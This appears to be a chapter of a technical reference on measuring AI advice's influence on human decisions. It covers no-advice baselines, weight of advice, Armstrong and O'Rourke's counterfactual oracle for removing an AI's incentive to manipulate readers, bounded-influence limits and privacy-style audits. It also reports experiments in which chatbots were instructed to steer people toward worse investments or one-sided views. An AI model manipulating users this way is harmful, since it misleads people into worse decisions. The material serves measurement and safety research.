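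People interpret silence, which complicates treating it as "no advice". *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) studied SpotMe, an assistant that decides when to step in. At first, some of the 16 participants couldn't tell whether it had chosen to stay silent or was just slow. One recalled thinking "why is it taking so long?" After looking through a record of its decisions, participants came to see its silence as deliberate.

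Withholding advice conveys information when people know it is deliberate. In the formal model of *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), withholding a recommendation signals that the probability of a bad outcome is intermediate. Suppose an algorithm gives a judge an assessment only when a defendant's risk is above 70% or below 30%. A judge who knows this rule and receives no assessment learns that the risk is between 30% and 70%, and may then decide differently than if the court didn't use the algorithm. A true P0 would have to come from a court without the algorithm, or from cases where the judge knows the assessment was withheld at random.

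A refusal is a stronger signal. If an AI declines to say whether two medicines are safe together, many people will take that as a warning. If they then avoid the combination, the answer "don't combine them" will appear to have little influence, because the refusal already had the same effect. Refusals can also affect how people treat later answers. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that when an AI advises only selectively, people who consider themselves experts stay willing to engage with it, while others engage less. An auditor who uses refusals as the baseline may therefore change the behaviour they are trying to measure.

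Using a conversation with an AI on another subject as the baseline controls for the effect of talking to an AI at all. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used this kind of control, in which the AI discussed a neutral, non-political topic. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, likewise compared personal advice with casual conversation. In their study, three-quarters of the participants who discussed a personal matter with a language model for 20 minutes reported following its advice, but some of them would surely have done the same thing anyway, so the rate at which people follow advice doesn't measure its influence without a baseline.

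Using static information as the baseline removes more of the measured influence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further than a 200-word message written by the same model. These figures imply an effect of about 10 points compared with no persuasion, so changing the baseline from nothing to a message would cut the measured influence by about 70%. Both figures are valid, since the 10 points are the effect of the AI's case as a whole and the 2.94 points are the effect of being able to discuss it.

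The text also has to be neutral if the comparison is meant to measure the effect of a biased adviser. In the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, people in the control group turned over information cards instead of talking to a model. The researchers chose cards that favoured one option, just as they told the model to argue for one side. The comparison therefore measures the difference between a one-sided conversation and one-sided reading, and misses any influence the two had in common.

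A search engine is a realistic alternative for many questions, although it has its own biases. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked people to choose an e-book with the help of either a search engine or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", and the search engine placed these near the top of its results, as commercial ones do. When the chatbot tried to persuade people, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% of those who used the search engine. The log ratio of these shares is 1.01 nats. It falls to 0.83 nats if the baseline is instead a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first.

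The sponsored books were chosen at random, so people choosing without any promotion should pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. This also provides a baseline without a control group. The log ratio from that baseline is 1.12 nats, but it measures only influence towards sponsored books. If a chatbot changed everybody's choice without favouring sponsored books, their share would stay at 20% and the measured influence would be zero.

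A study can use a human adviser as the baseline either by letting people advise in their own words or by keeping the advice the same and changing only its label. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* took the first approach with human persuaders. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) took the second in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*. They averaged the judgements of about 50 earlier participants and presented the result as coming from either a person or an AI. The label affected how often people used the advice, and the direction of the effect depended on which source they thought was better at the task. Among those who did use the advice, the label made little difference to how they used it. Changing only the label isolates the effect of the stated source, but it leaves out any differences in what the AI would have advised or how it would have phrased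 it.

Another model's answer, the trusted reference discussed earlier, has the practical advantage that engineers can produce it for any question at almost no cost.

### Decide, see the advice, decide again

Using the person's own earlier judgement as the no-advice baseline seems to avoid the fundamental problem. In a two-stage design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor paradigm, a person decides, sees the advice and then decides again, so the researcher observes both decisions for the same person and question.

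The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (second judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement).

Suppose someone first puts the chance of rain at 40%, the adviser says 80%, and the person changes their estimate to 60%. They moved 20 of the 40 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. The weight is zero if they ignore the advice and one if they adopt it. A negative weight means they moved away from the advice.

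The formula becomes unstable when the first judgement is close to the advice. If the person begins at 78% and moves to 90% after the same advice of 80%, the weight is 6. Researchers usually cap it at 1, but Vodrahalli and colleagues capped it at 5 because people sometimes become more confident than their adviser. If the person starts at exactly 80%, the weight is undefined, although the advice may still have stopped them from changing their mind.

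In the running example, the weight of advice is the same for both answers. If we treat the answer "B" as advice to choose B with probability 1, the weight is (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.5. If we treat "A" as advice to choose B with probability 0, it is (0.10 − 0.20) / (0 − 0.20) = 0.5. This equals the ε in Oberman's model, the share of behaviour that follows the advice. But the KL divergence from P0 is 0.38 nats for "B" and only 0.04 for "A". The weight of advice measures how much attention people pay to an adviser, and someone who already mostly agrees can pay full attention without changing their behaviour much.

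The larger problem is that committing to a first judgement changes the second. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image, while the other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis first. After seeing the AI's results, those eight revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI.

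The AI flagged a finding whenever it was at least 60% confident, so Fogliato and colleagues could estimate the flag's effect from the jump in diagnoses at that threshold. The jump was 0.24 for radiologists who saw the AI's results at once and 0.11 for those who decided first. Even 0.11 may overstate the flag's effect, because the radiologists who decided first added only 47 flagged findings after seeing the AI's results, about 4% of all those it flagged for them. The exact sizes are uncertain with so few participants, but a two-stage test would clearly have understated the AI's influence on radiologists who see its results from the start.

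Fogliato and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including the mental effort of reopening a finished case and people's reluctance to reverse themselves. The first judgement may also be unusual because somebody who knows that advice is coming might think less carefully, or more carefully if they expect to be corrected. Vodrahalli and colleagues paid participants a bonus based on their accuracy both before and after the advice, which gave them a reason to take the first judgement seriously.

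The distortion disappears if the real service also works in two stages. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) report in *The Value of AI Advice* that experts in high-stakes work commonly judge a case before the AI advises them. Their example is a product that hundreds of institutions use to check chest X-rays after a radiologist has read them. The radiologist's revision is the influence to measure for that product, but revision of an earlier judgment isn't the right measure for a chatbot that people consult before they have formed a view.

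A better study design for the chatbot would use two groups. Researchers would take P0 from the first judgements of people who decide before seeing the advice, and Pm from people who see the advice immediately. The drawback is that researchers would no longer compare two judgements from the same person, so the bounds on changed decisions would apply again.

Another option is to predict the decision a person would have made without advice. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, note that this independent decision can be observed only if it comes before the AI's recommendation. When the recommendation is shown immediately, they infer the independent decision from a statistical model trained on other people's unaided decisions. They model AI assistance as a change in the weight a person gives each feature of the case. This provides a P0 for every decision, including ones where withholding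 advice would be impractical. But any error in the prediction looks like influence. If the model predicts that someone would choose B with probability 0.10 when the truth is 0.20, the log ratio for the answer "B" rises from 1.10 to 1.79 nats.

### No advice today and no AI ever

P0 also depends on how far back the absence of advice goes. It can describe what a person would do if the AI didn't answer this question, or what they would do if they had never used an AI. For a new user these are nearly the same, but over time they can diverge in two directions.

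First, unaided skill may fade with reliance, as it does for Oberman's driver. Suppose a person would find the right option 50% of the time if they had never used an AI. After a year of relying on one, they find it 20% of the time alone and 90% of the time with its advice. The log ratio for the right option is 1.50 nats if the baseline is their unaided skill today, and 0.59 nats if it is the skill they would have had without ever using an AI. Measured against today's skill, the AI would appear more helpful the more it had weakened its user.

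The second possibility is that the person absorbs the AI's opinions. Suppose they would originally have picked B with probability 0.20, but after months of hearing the AI recommend B, they pick it with probability 0.55 unprompted and 0.60 when the AI recommends it again. The log ratio for today's answer is only 0.09 nats, although the person is three times as likely to pick B as they would have been without the AI. The baseline now includes the past influence, so a limit on today's answer alone would not cover it.

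There is some evidence that conversations with AI have lasting effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. An experimenter who advises people one month and withholds advice on the same subject the next would therefore not be observing unadvised people. In the trial reported by *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), talking to a chatbot every day for 28 days shifted participants' choices of whom to talk to about personal issues, even among those who had not chosen to use it for emotional support. A person's no-advice baseline includes whom they would ask instead, so using an AI can change that part of the baseline too.

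Which version of P0 is correct depends on what it is used to decide. Someone deciding whether to release a particular answer needs to know what this user would do now without it, while someone deciding whether a school should introduce an AI tutor needs to know how pupils would develop without one.

### Withholding answers at random

The most direct way to observe the baseline for today's answer is to withhold some answers at random. A service might replace one answer in a hundred with a blank page and record what the users who see it do. Because the selection is random, a blank carries no information about the question, and the users who receive one don't differ systematically from the rest. Users need to know that the blanks are random, or they may read them as refusals.

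Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the same device for a different purpose. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI that can only answer questions, and they wanted to remove its incentive to manipulate the people who read its answers. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. Someone asks the oracle to predict a measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months.
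2. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. This is called an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automatic scorer waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.
4. If there is no erasure, the system ends the oracle's run with a reward of zero and only then shows people the answer.

The oracle's reward is therefore

R = I · S(F, o),

where o is its answer, I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that favours honest predictions, such as −(F − o)². The oracle can earn or lose reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is the expected value of F in a world where the answer stays hidden. In other words, the oracle has to predict the no-advice baseline.

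Their experiment shows how the two worlds can differ. A small neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies in a simulation where published predictions were partly self-fulfilling. After publication, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6, publishing a prediction of 6 raises its profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. An auditor who compared the two sets of outcomes could measure the effect of publication, which here is 30%.

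Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after the first one's answer is erased. The first oracle might expect this, and would then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. An auditor who withholds a chatbot's answers has the same problem, because a user who gets a blank page can open another chatbot within seconds. If they do, their decision reflects the other chatbot's advice and can't serve as a no-advice baseline.

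Random withholding does not show how people would behave if they had never had advice. Users who receive a blank today have still read the AI's earlier answers, and may have lost skills or adopted opinions as a result. Withholding more answers in a row doesn't solve this. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, a forum post about the same design, a reader suggests that the oracle should assume that people will ignore all its future answers as well as the current one. The author replies that such a run of erasures would be very improbable and would probably make the user act very frustrated. If each erasure has a probability of 1%, ten in a row have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Even if that happened, the user would be a poor model of someone who had never had an assistant.

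To estimate the baseline for "no AI ever", researchers would have to randomise access itself and keep some people away from the AI from the start. Even that works only if the two groups don't affect each other, an assumption Kallus makes explicit. But people without access may talk to colleagues who have it, or read text that an AI wrote. As an AI becomes more widely used, fewer people remain unaffected enough to serve as a comparison group.

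A service also cannot ethically withhold advice at random from someone who asks whether to call an ambulance. So for the decisions where influence matters most, P0 often has to come from older records, a model or people's answers to hypothetical questions.

### A limit relative to a chosen baseline

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) makes the choice of baseline an explicit part of a limit on influence. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so safety research should limit how these systems change preferences over time instead of treating preferences as fixed. They call one of their proposed constraints bounded influence.

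Let θ be the person's preferences at time t, let π be the AI's policy (its rule for choosing what to do), and let π0 be a baseline policy. The constraint starts from the distance between the preferences one would expect under each policy:

Δ(t) = d( expected θ at time t under π, expected θ at time t under π0 ).

It then sets two limits:

the sum of Δ(t) over all times ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δmax at every time.

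Nobody can observe preferences directly, so Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices a person would make in a fixed situation. Suppose someone would pick option B with probability 0.20 throughout under the baseline policy, and the AI raises this to 0.30 for ten days. Measured by total variation distance, Δ is 0.10 on each day. The AI complies with any δmax of at least 0.10, and it uses up 1.0 of the total budget B. A single lasting change therefore counts against the budget again on every day it lasts.

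Kanwal and Tran describe δmax as a limit on the speed of change. But in their formula, Δ(t) is the total gap at time t, not the latest change. With δmax at 0.10, the AI could raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.30 in one day but could not raise it to 0.35, however slowly. A speed limit would have to compare each day's gap with the previous day's.

The formula also averages the preferences before comparing them, so opposite effects cancel, as the pushes towards A and B partly did in the running example. An AI that randomly pushed people to one extreme or the other could have a distance of zero.

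This approach has the advantage of comparing whole histories. If π0 is a world in which the person never had the AI, the constraint covers opinions they absorbed from it months ago, which a comparison with the AI staying silent only today would miss. But someone has to predict the history without the AI, and the methods described above can't observe it for long.

Kanwal and Tran do not say which baseline is right. They suggest minimal intervention in some contexts, and a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline works poorly when a person is already on a harmful path, as with addiction. An AI that helps someone stop drinking when they would otherwise continue has a large influence, so a strict limit would forbid that help. The choice of baseline is therefore partly a moral judgement about which changes need a justification, and they say their framework is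 meant to make such judgements explicit.

### What each measure needs

Calculating channel capacity requires a list of the answers the AI could give, which no one can write out for a chatbot that produces free text. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which has such a list because it must choose from a fixed set of answers that people consider safe. The set can include a blank answer. With 32 allowed answers, the capacity can't exceed ln 32, or 3.47 nats, and no one has to study how people respond to establish that limit.

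| Measure | What one has to know | Where "no advice" comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence, KL divergence and total variation distance | P0 and Pm in the same situation | P0 is essential, and the result depends on which baseline it describes |
| Share of decisions changed | P0, Pm and how they pair up within each person | P0 is essential, and experiments usually give only a range |
| Weight of advice | The advice and both judgements, on one scale | The first judgement serves as the baseline |
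| Mutual information | Pm for each answer and how often the AI gives it | Not needed; the average over the AI's answers replaces it |
| Channel capacity and maximal leakage | Every possible answer and Pm for each | Needed only if silence counts as an answer |
| Bounded influence | Preferences over time under the AI and under the baseline policy | Somebody has to choose the baseline policy |

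## Which of these quantities can be estimated from data?

Total variation distance and KL divergence are easiest to estimate when people choose between a few common options. Researchers show the AI's answer to one randomly chosen group and not to another. The share of each group that picks an option estimates the probability of that choice with or without the answer, and both quantities can be calculated from these shares. Estimation is much harder for rare actions, free text and answers that haven't been tested.

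### A few common options

Write pm(a) for the share of the advised group that takes action a, and p0(a) for the share of the unadvised group. To estimate the KL divergence, researchers use these shares in its formula in place of the true probabilities. For total variation distance, the estimate is

half the sum, over all actions a, of |pm(a) − p0(a)|.

Suppose the groups match the running example exactly, so 60% of those who see the answer "B" pick B, compared with 20% of the others. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, meaning that intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of studies.

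| | Estimate | 100 people per group | 1,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| KL(Pm ‖ P0) | 0.38 | 0.12 to 0.64 | 0.30 to 0.46 |
| Max-divergence | 1.10 | 0.68 to 1.52 | 0.96 to 1.23 |

A hundred people per group is enough to show that the answer has an effect, but the KL divergence is still uncertain by a factor of five. Estimating mutual information doesn't require an unadvised group. If 100 people see "A" and 100 others see "B", the estimate is 0.148 nats, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.22.

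Small samples make all of these estimates too high on average. A distance can't be negative, so chance differences between the groups count as influence whichever way they go. If an answer changes nothing, the estimated KL divergence still averages about

(k − 1) / n,

where k is the number of options and n the number of people in each group. With two options and 100 people per group this is only 0.01 nats. With 100 equally popular options and 1,000 people per group it is about 0.1 nats, and the estimated total variation distance averages 0.18, although the true values are zero. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the labels "advised" and "unadvised" many times and recalculating. The average after shuffling is roughly what chance alone would produce.

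*Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a sample size that works whatever the true probabilities are. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* guarantees, with confidence 1 − α, that the errors in the estimated probabilities of all combinations of answer and action add up to at most e if the number of observations is

n = (2/e²) · ln( (2^(answers × actions) − 2) / α ).

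For two answers and two actions, with e = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is 1,127 people. For ten answers and ten actions, it is about 14,500.

### Rare actions

Max-divergence is easy to estimate in the running example because both options are common. In general, it depends on the action with the largest ratio, which may be very rare. A study needs about 23,500 people in each group to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. That difference is a log ratio of only ln 2 = 0.69 nats.

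If none of n people take an action, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. To show that an answer keeps the probability of a disastrous step below three in a million, researchers would need to give it to about a million people and see none of them take the step. Even if the true probability were one in a million, they would see at least one case 63% of the time and fail to show this.

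With a few thousand people per group, a study can miss very large ratios. Suppose an answer raises the chance of the disastrous step from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a max-divergence of 4.6 nats. If 3,400 people receive this answer, there is a 71% chance that none of them takes the step.

The simple estimate of max-divergence is the largest ratio between observed shares. It can be too low because it misses actions that nobody in the sample took, or too high because taking the largest ratio favors those inflated by chance. If even one advised person does something that no unadvised person did, the estimate is infinite. Without further assumptions, no sample can establish a finite upper limit on max-divergence or KL(Pm ‖ P0), because an action missing from the data might be possible with advice and impossible without it.

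A large AI service could run an experiment on millions of people by withholding some answers at random. Its logs would record what users typed next, but usually not whether they took a medicine or sold shares.

### Free text and long records

Mutual information is easy to estimate when there are only a few possible answers and actions, but advice often affects things with far more possible values, such as an essay or a year of decisions. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves that no method can establish a large lower bound on mutual information with high confidence from a modest sample unless it assumes something about the distribution.

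Their argument goes through entropy, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. Suppose 10,000 people each write a different text. The variety of possible texts might be unlimited, or everyone might have drawn from a fixed list of 20 billion. The sample can't distinguish these cases, because 10,000 random draws from such a long list would almost never repeat. A cautious statistician therefore can't certify more entropy than the list has, which is ln(20 billion) = 23.7 nats. In general, McAllester and Stratos show that the certified value from N samples is almost never above

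ln(2kN²),

where k is a constant that determines how reliably the limit holds. The example uses k = 100.

For a single yes-or-no decision this hardly matters, because the mutual information can't exceed 0.69 nats. But suppose an AI completely determines 100 yes-or-no decisions for each user, choosing its answers by coin toss. The mutual information is then 69 nats, and certifying it without assumptions would take about 80 trillion users. If researchers assume that each decision depends only on the AI's answer about that decision, they can estimate the decisions one at a time and add up the results. A few hundred users would be enough, but the total would be wrong if an answer also affected later decisions.

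KL divergence has a similar limit. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that n samples from each of two distributions can't certify a KL divergence above about ln n. An answer that raises the probability of a disaster from one in a million to 1 produces a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, so certifying that figure would take about a million people in each group. A small study could easily show that the answer was dangerous, but not how unlikely the disaster would have been without it.

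### Untested answers

Channel capacity is defined over every answer the AI could give, but an experiment includes only the answers that researchers test. Adding an answer can never reduce the capacity, so the capacity of the tested answers is a lower bound on the full capacity. In the running example, an auditor who tested only silence and the answer "A" would find a capacity of 0.010 nats. Testing "B" as well would raise the estimate to 0.149 nats.

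A wider search creates a different error. Suppose researchers test 100 answers on 100 people each, and none of the answers has any effect, so each person picks B with probability 0.20. By chance, the share who pick B would range from roughly 10% after one answer to 30% after another. A calculation that treats these shares as the true probabilities would give a capacity of at least 0.03 nats, although the true capacity is zero. Researchers can avoid this error by choosing the most influential answers with one set of people and measuring their effects with another.

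### Privacy auditing

Privacy researchers have the same difficulty when they check whether software really provides the ε that its designers claim. They can't test every dataset and every output, so they look for a single case that breaks the limit. D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026), in *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms*, describe a procedure of this kind:

1. Choose two datasets that differ in one person's data. The part that differs is called a canary.
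2. Run the software many times on each dataset, and look for an event that happens much more often with one than with the other.
3. Fix that event, run the software again on both datasets, and count how often the event occurs in these new runs.
4. Calculate a lower confidence limit for the higher probability, α, and an upper confidence limit for the lower one, β.
5. Conclude that ε is at least ln( (αlow − δ) / βhigh ).

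*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) applies the formula to an event and its complement and keeps the larger result, which suits the two-sided max-divergence. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) uses a similar procedure to look for errors in privacy software.

An audit of an adviser would use an answer and silence in place of the two datasets, and a person in place of each run of the software. For the same 100 advised and 100 unadvised people, the lower limit on the probability of choosing B is 0.497 with advice, and the upper limit is 0.292 without it. With δ = 0, the max-divergence is therefore at least ln(0.497/0.292) = 0.53 nats, about half the true value of 1.10. With 1,000 people per group, the lower bound would be 0.92 nats.

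D'Silva and colleagues audited the published code of PrivDPR, a method for releasing data about networks, such as who knows whom. For every pair of networks they tried, they certified an ε higher than its designers claimed. One such pair is enough to refute the claim for that code. But they stress that an audit that finds no violation proves nothing about other pairs or other events. Detecting the violation also depended on which property of the released network they measured, since only some properties revealed it. An auditor of advice similarly has to choose which of a person's actions to record.

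In privacy, a mathematical proof can give an upper bound on ε, and an audit gives a lower bound. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) studies the gap between these bounds for DP-SGD, a common method of training AI models privately, and suggests that the proofs may greatly overstate the true ε. An experiment on advice gives only a lower bound, because nobody has a proof about how people respond.

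Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) say in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that audits of this type take hundreds or thousands of runs, which for advice means hundreds or thousands of people for each answer tested. Privacy researchers have therefore developed audits that need only one run. The auditor randomly varies many people's records at once, runs the software, and tries to guess from the output which version of each record went in. If the guesses are right with probability g, the estimate of ε is ln( g / (1 − g) ).

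The running example shows why the auditor should be allowed to skip some guesses. An auditor who sees what each person chose and always guesses that the AI recommended it is right 75% of the time, which gives an estimate of ln 3 = 1.10 nats. If the auditor guesses only when the person chose B, six guesses in seven are right, and the estimate rises to ln 6 = 1.79 nats, which is the true max-divergence between the two answers.

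One could audit an adviser in one run by randomising many answers to the same user. Keinan and colleagues prove that this method can fail to detect even unlimited privacy losses, and their three examples also apply to advice.

- A program publishes one randomly chosen record in full. The auditor has to guess about many other records too, and does little better than chance overall. Similarly, one decisive answer might be lost among thousands that have no effect.
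- A program publishes the whole dataset with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. The best guesses are right 50.5% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0.02 nats when the true ε is infinite. An adviser that rarely has any influence, but then has total influence, would look just as harmless.
- A program publishes only whether an odd or even number of people said "yes". Each record affects the output, but nobody can infer one record without knowing all the others. A user who acts only when two answers agree could create the same problem.

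*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that requires no experiments. It compares the real data with substitutes generated by another model, and tests whether an attacker can use the trained system to tell them apart. This takes far fewer resources, but the audit can overestimate the privacy loss if the substitutes are unrealistic and underestimate it if the attacker is weak. An audit of advice that replaces the unadvised group with a model's predictions can overestimate influence in the same way, so its result is no longer a safe lower bound.

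### Three experiments with published shares

Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation study is the largest of the three, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read the one-sided information cards. The others talked for at least five turns to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which also argued for one side. Afterwards participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by giving up part of their bonus. The figures below are for the version in which the model was not instructed to manipulate. The three rows about switching cover only people who initially leaned against the side the model or the cards argued for, and show how many of them crossed the midpoint of the scale. The row about the bonus covers everyone in the investment task.

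*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in a criminal court in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person must post cash bail to be released. A simple algorithm scores the person's risk from their age and criminal history and recommends whether to require cash bail. The judge saw the score in a randomly chosen 948 of the 1,891 cases.

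In the third experiment, reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. However the index performs, the first is better for anyone who invests up to 66 units per period, and the second is better for anyone who invests more. Each choice is therefore objectively right or wrong, but hard enough that many people make a mistake. 300 investors received no advice, and another 600 consulted a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to promote either the better or the worse fund, chosen at random.

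None of these studies reports a divergence, so the last three columns of the table were calculated for this reference from the published counts and shares. The max-divergence is two-sided.

| Outcome | Comparison group | With AI | Total variation | KL | Max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Akbulut and colleagues** | | | | | |
| Switched sides on a policy | 31.5% | 45.7% | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.37 |
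| Switched preferred investment | 35.2% | 62.3% | 0.27 | 0.152 | 0.57 |
| Put bonus into chosen investment | 52.1% | 59.9% | 0.08 | 0.012 | 0.18 |
| Switched preferred supplement | 46.3% | 40.7% | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.13 |
| **Ben-Michael and colleagues** | | | | | |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% | 0.004 | 0.00004 | 0.02 |
| Cash bail, when the algorithm recommends it | 43.3% | 51.6% | 0.08 | 0.014 | 0.18 |
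| Cash bail, when it recommends release | 14.9% | 11.4% | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| **Greubel and colleagues** | | | | | |
| Chose the better fund, chatbot promotes it | 63.7% | 87.2% | 0.24 | 0.140 | 1.04 |
| Chose the better fund, chatbot promotes the other | 63.7% | 34.4% | 0.29 | 0.176 | 0.62 |

In the court trial, seeing the scores barely changed how often the judge set cash bail overall, because two opposite shifts almost canceled. The judge set it more often when the algorithm recommended it and less often when the algorithm recommended release. Averaged over the two recommendations, the KL divergence is about 0.008 nats, 200 times the overall figure. By the formula for small samples, chance alone would produce about a quarter of that. Ben-Michael and colleagues could split the cases this way because they knew what the algorithm recommended even when the judge didn't see it. A chatbot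 experiment can't be split this way, because nobody knows what the chatbot would have said to the people who never talked to it.

Even the larger figure is small. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on such tools and conclude that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The trial may slightly understate the effect, because a judge who sees the scores in half of all cases could learn roughly how they work and apply the same reasoning in the others.

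In the investment experiment, helpful advice has the larger max-divergence. It reduced the share of wrong choices from 36.3% to 12.8%, a factor of 2.8, whereas harmful advice reduced the share of right choices by a factor of only 1.9. The one-sided version is larger for harmful advice, at 0.59 nats compared with 0.31 for helpful advice. When Greubel and colleagues asked the model which fund was better without telling it to promote either, it was right in 99% of test cases. The model could therefore have given the right answer to the investors who followed its advice to the worse fund.

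Randomizing which fund the chatbot promotes also makes it possible to estimate mutual information. If the chatbot promotes the better and the worse fund equally often, the mutual information between its instruction and the investor's choice is 0.157 nats, close to the 0.148 nats in the running example. The average KL divergence from the no-advice group is 0.158 nats, so nearly all of the influence is steering. Since the instruction can affect the choice only through what the chatbot says, 0.157 nats is a lower bound on the mutual information between the conversations and the choices.

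The mutual information is more reliable than the comparisons with no advice, because Greubel and colleagues ran their main groups on different days. Participants therefore weren't randomly assigned to a chatbot or no advice, and the groups differed somewhat. Adjusting for these differences changed the estimated effects only a little, from 23.6 to 21.6 percentage points for helpful advice and from 29.3 to 30.2 for harmful advice. Differences that weren't measured could still affect these estimates.

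The results of Akbulut and colleagues depend heavily on which outcome is measured. In the investment task, the max-divergence is 0.57 nats for a hypothetical allocation of money and 0.18 for the decision to stake a real bonus on it. For supplements, people who talked to the model switched less often than people who read the cards, though the difference was not statistically significant. A divergence can't be negative, so this shortfall counts as influence just as an excess would. The observed total variation distance was 0.056, while a model exactly as persuasive as the cards would have produced about 0.025 by chance.

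The audit formula gives lower bounds that are smaller than these point estimates. In the investment task, 314 of 504 people with the model and 153 of 435 with the cards switched their preferred investment. The formula gives a max-divergence of at least 0.37 nats, compared with the point estimate of 0.57. A real audit would need new participants to confirm this figure, because the investment task had the largest effect.

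### Indices based on a first decision

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, take the other approach and record what each person decides before and after seeing the AI's advice. They apply a set of indices to four studies of medical diagnosis, with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Some of these indices are simple shares:

- *Dominance strength* is the share of cases in which the clinician changes the decision after seeing the AI's advice.
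- *Deference strength* is the share in which the clinician changes it to agree with the AI.
- *AI decision impact* is an odds ratio that compares the odds of an error without the AI to the odds with it. Above 1, the AI's support goes with fewer errors.

Their influence index is

reliability(final decision, AI) − reliability(first decision, AI),

where reliability is a statistical measure of how well two sets of judgements agree. The subtraction removes the agreement that existed before the advice. This makes a real difference, because final decisions agreed with the AI in up to 81% of cases, but the highest influence index in the four studies was only 0.27, for X-rays. Most of the agreement would have been there anyway.

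One can't convert the index into a divergence without the underlying shares. If reliability is measured with Cohen's kappa, for example, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The index would then be 0.5 for the person in the running example, if they decided once before the advice and once after. It would be 0 for an AI that always says "B", as mutual information is, because kappa treats agreement with a constant answer as chance agreement.

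This design has a clear advantage over the other three because it directly counts the decisions that changed, where separate groups would give only a range. But as in the study of veterinary radiologists, the AI may influence people less once they have committed to a first decision than it would have from the start. Campagner and colleagues see signs of this in their data. They measure "self-anchoring bias" as the ratio of the odds that clinicians stick to a wrong first decision when the AI is right to the odds that they correct it. For MRI scans the ratio was 6.94.

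### What the experiments leave out

Most of the experiments observe each person make a given choice once, so they can't show how any individual's probabilities changed. Dividing the participants into groups can reveal some of the variation between people. In the investment experiment, 12.3% of the people who invested at least 67 units chose the worse fund without advice, and 51.6% chose it when the chatbot promoted it. The max-divergence for this group is 1.43 nats, more than twice the 0.62 for all participants. Among people who invested less, who usually chose badly even without advice, it is 0.58. Finer divisions might reveal groups that are even more susceptible, but each group would contain fewer people and give a noisier estimate.

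Repeated decisions by the same person would help. The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' studies averaged about 45 decisions each, which is enough to estimate roughly how often each clinician changes their mind but too few to estimate the probability of rare actions. An action that a clinician never takes in 45 cases might still have a probability of nearly 7%.

The experiments also average over many different conversations as if they were one answer. This understates the influence of the most persuasive conversations, just as averaging over people understates the effect on the most susceptible. Participants could read fixed texts instead, but then the AI couldn't respond to what they say, which is part of what the researchers want to measure.

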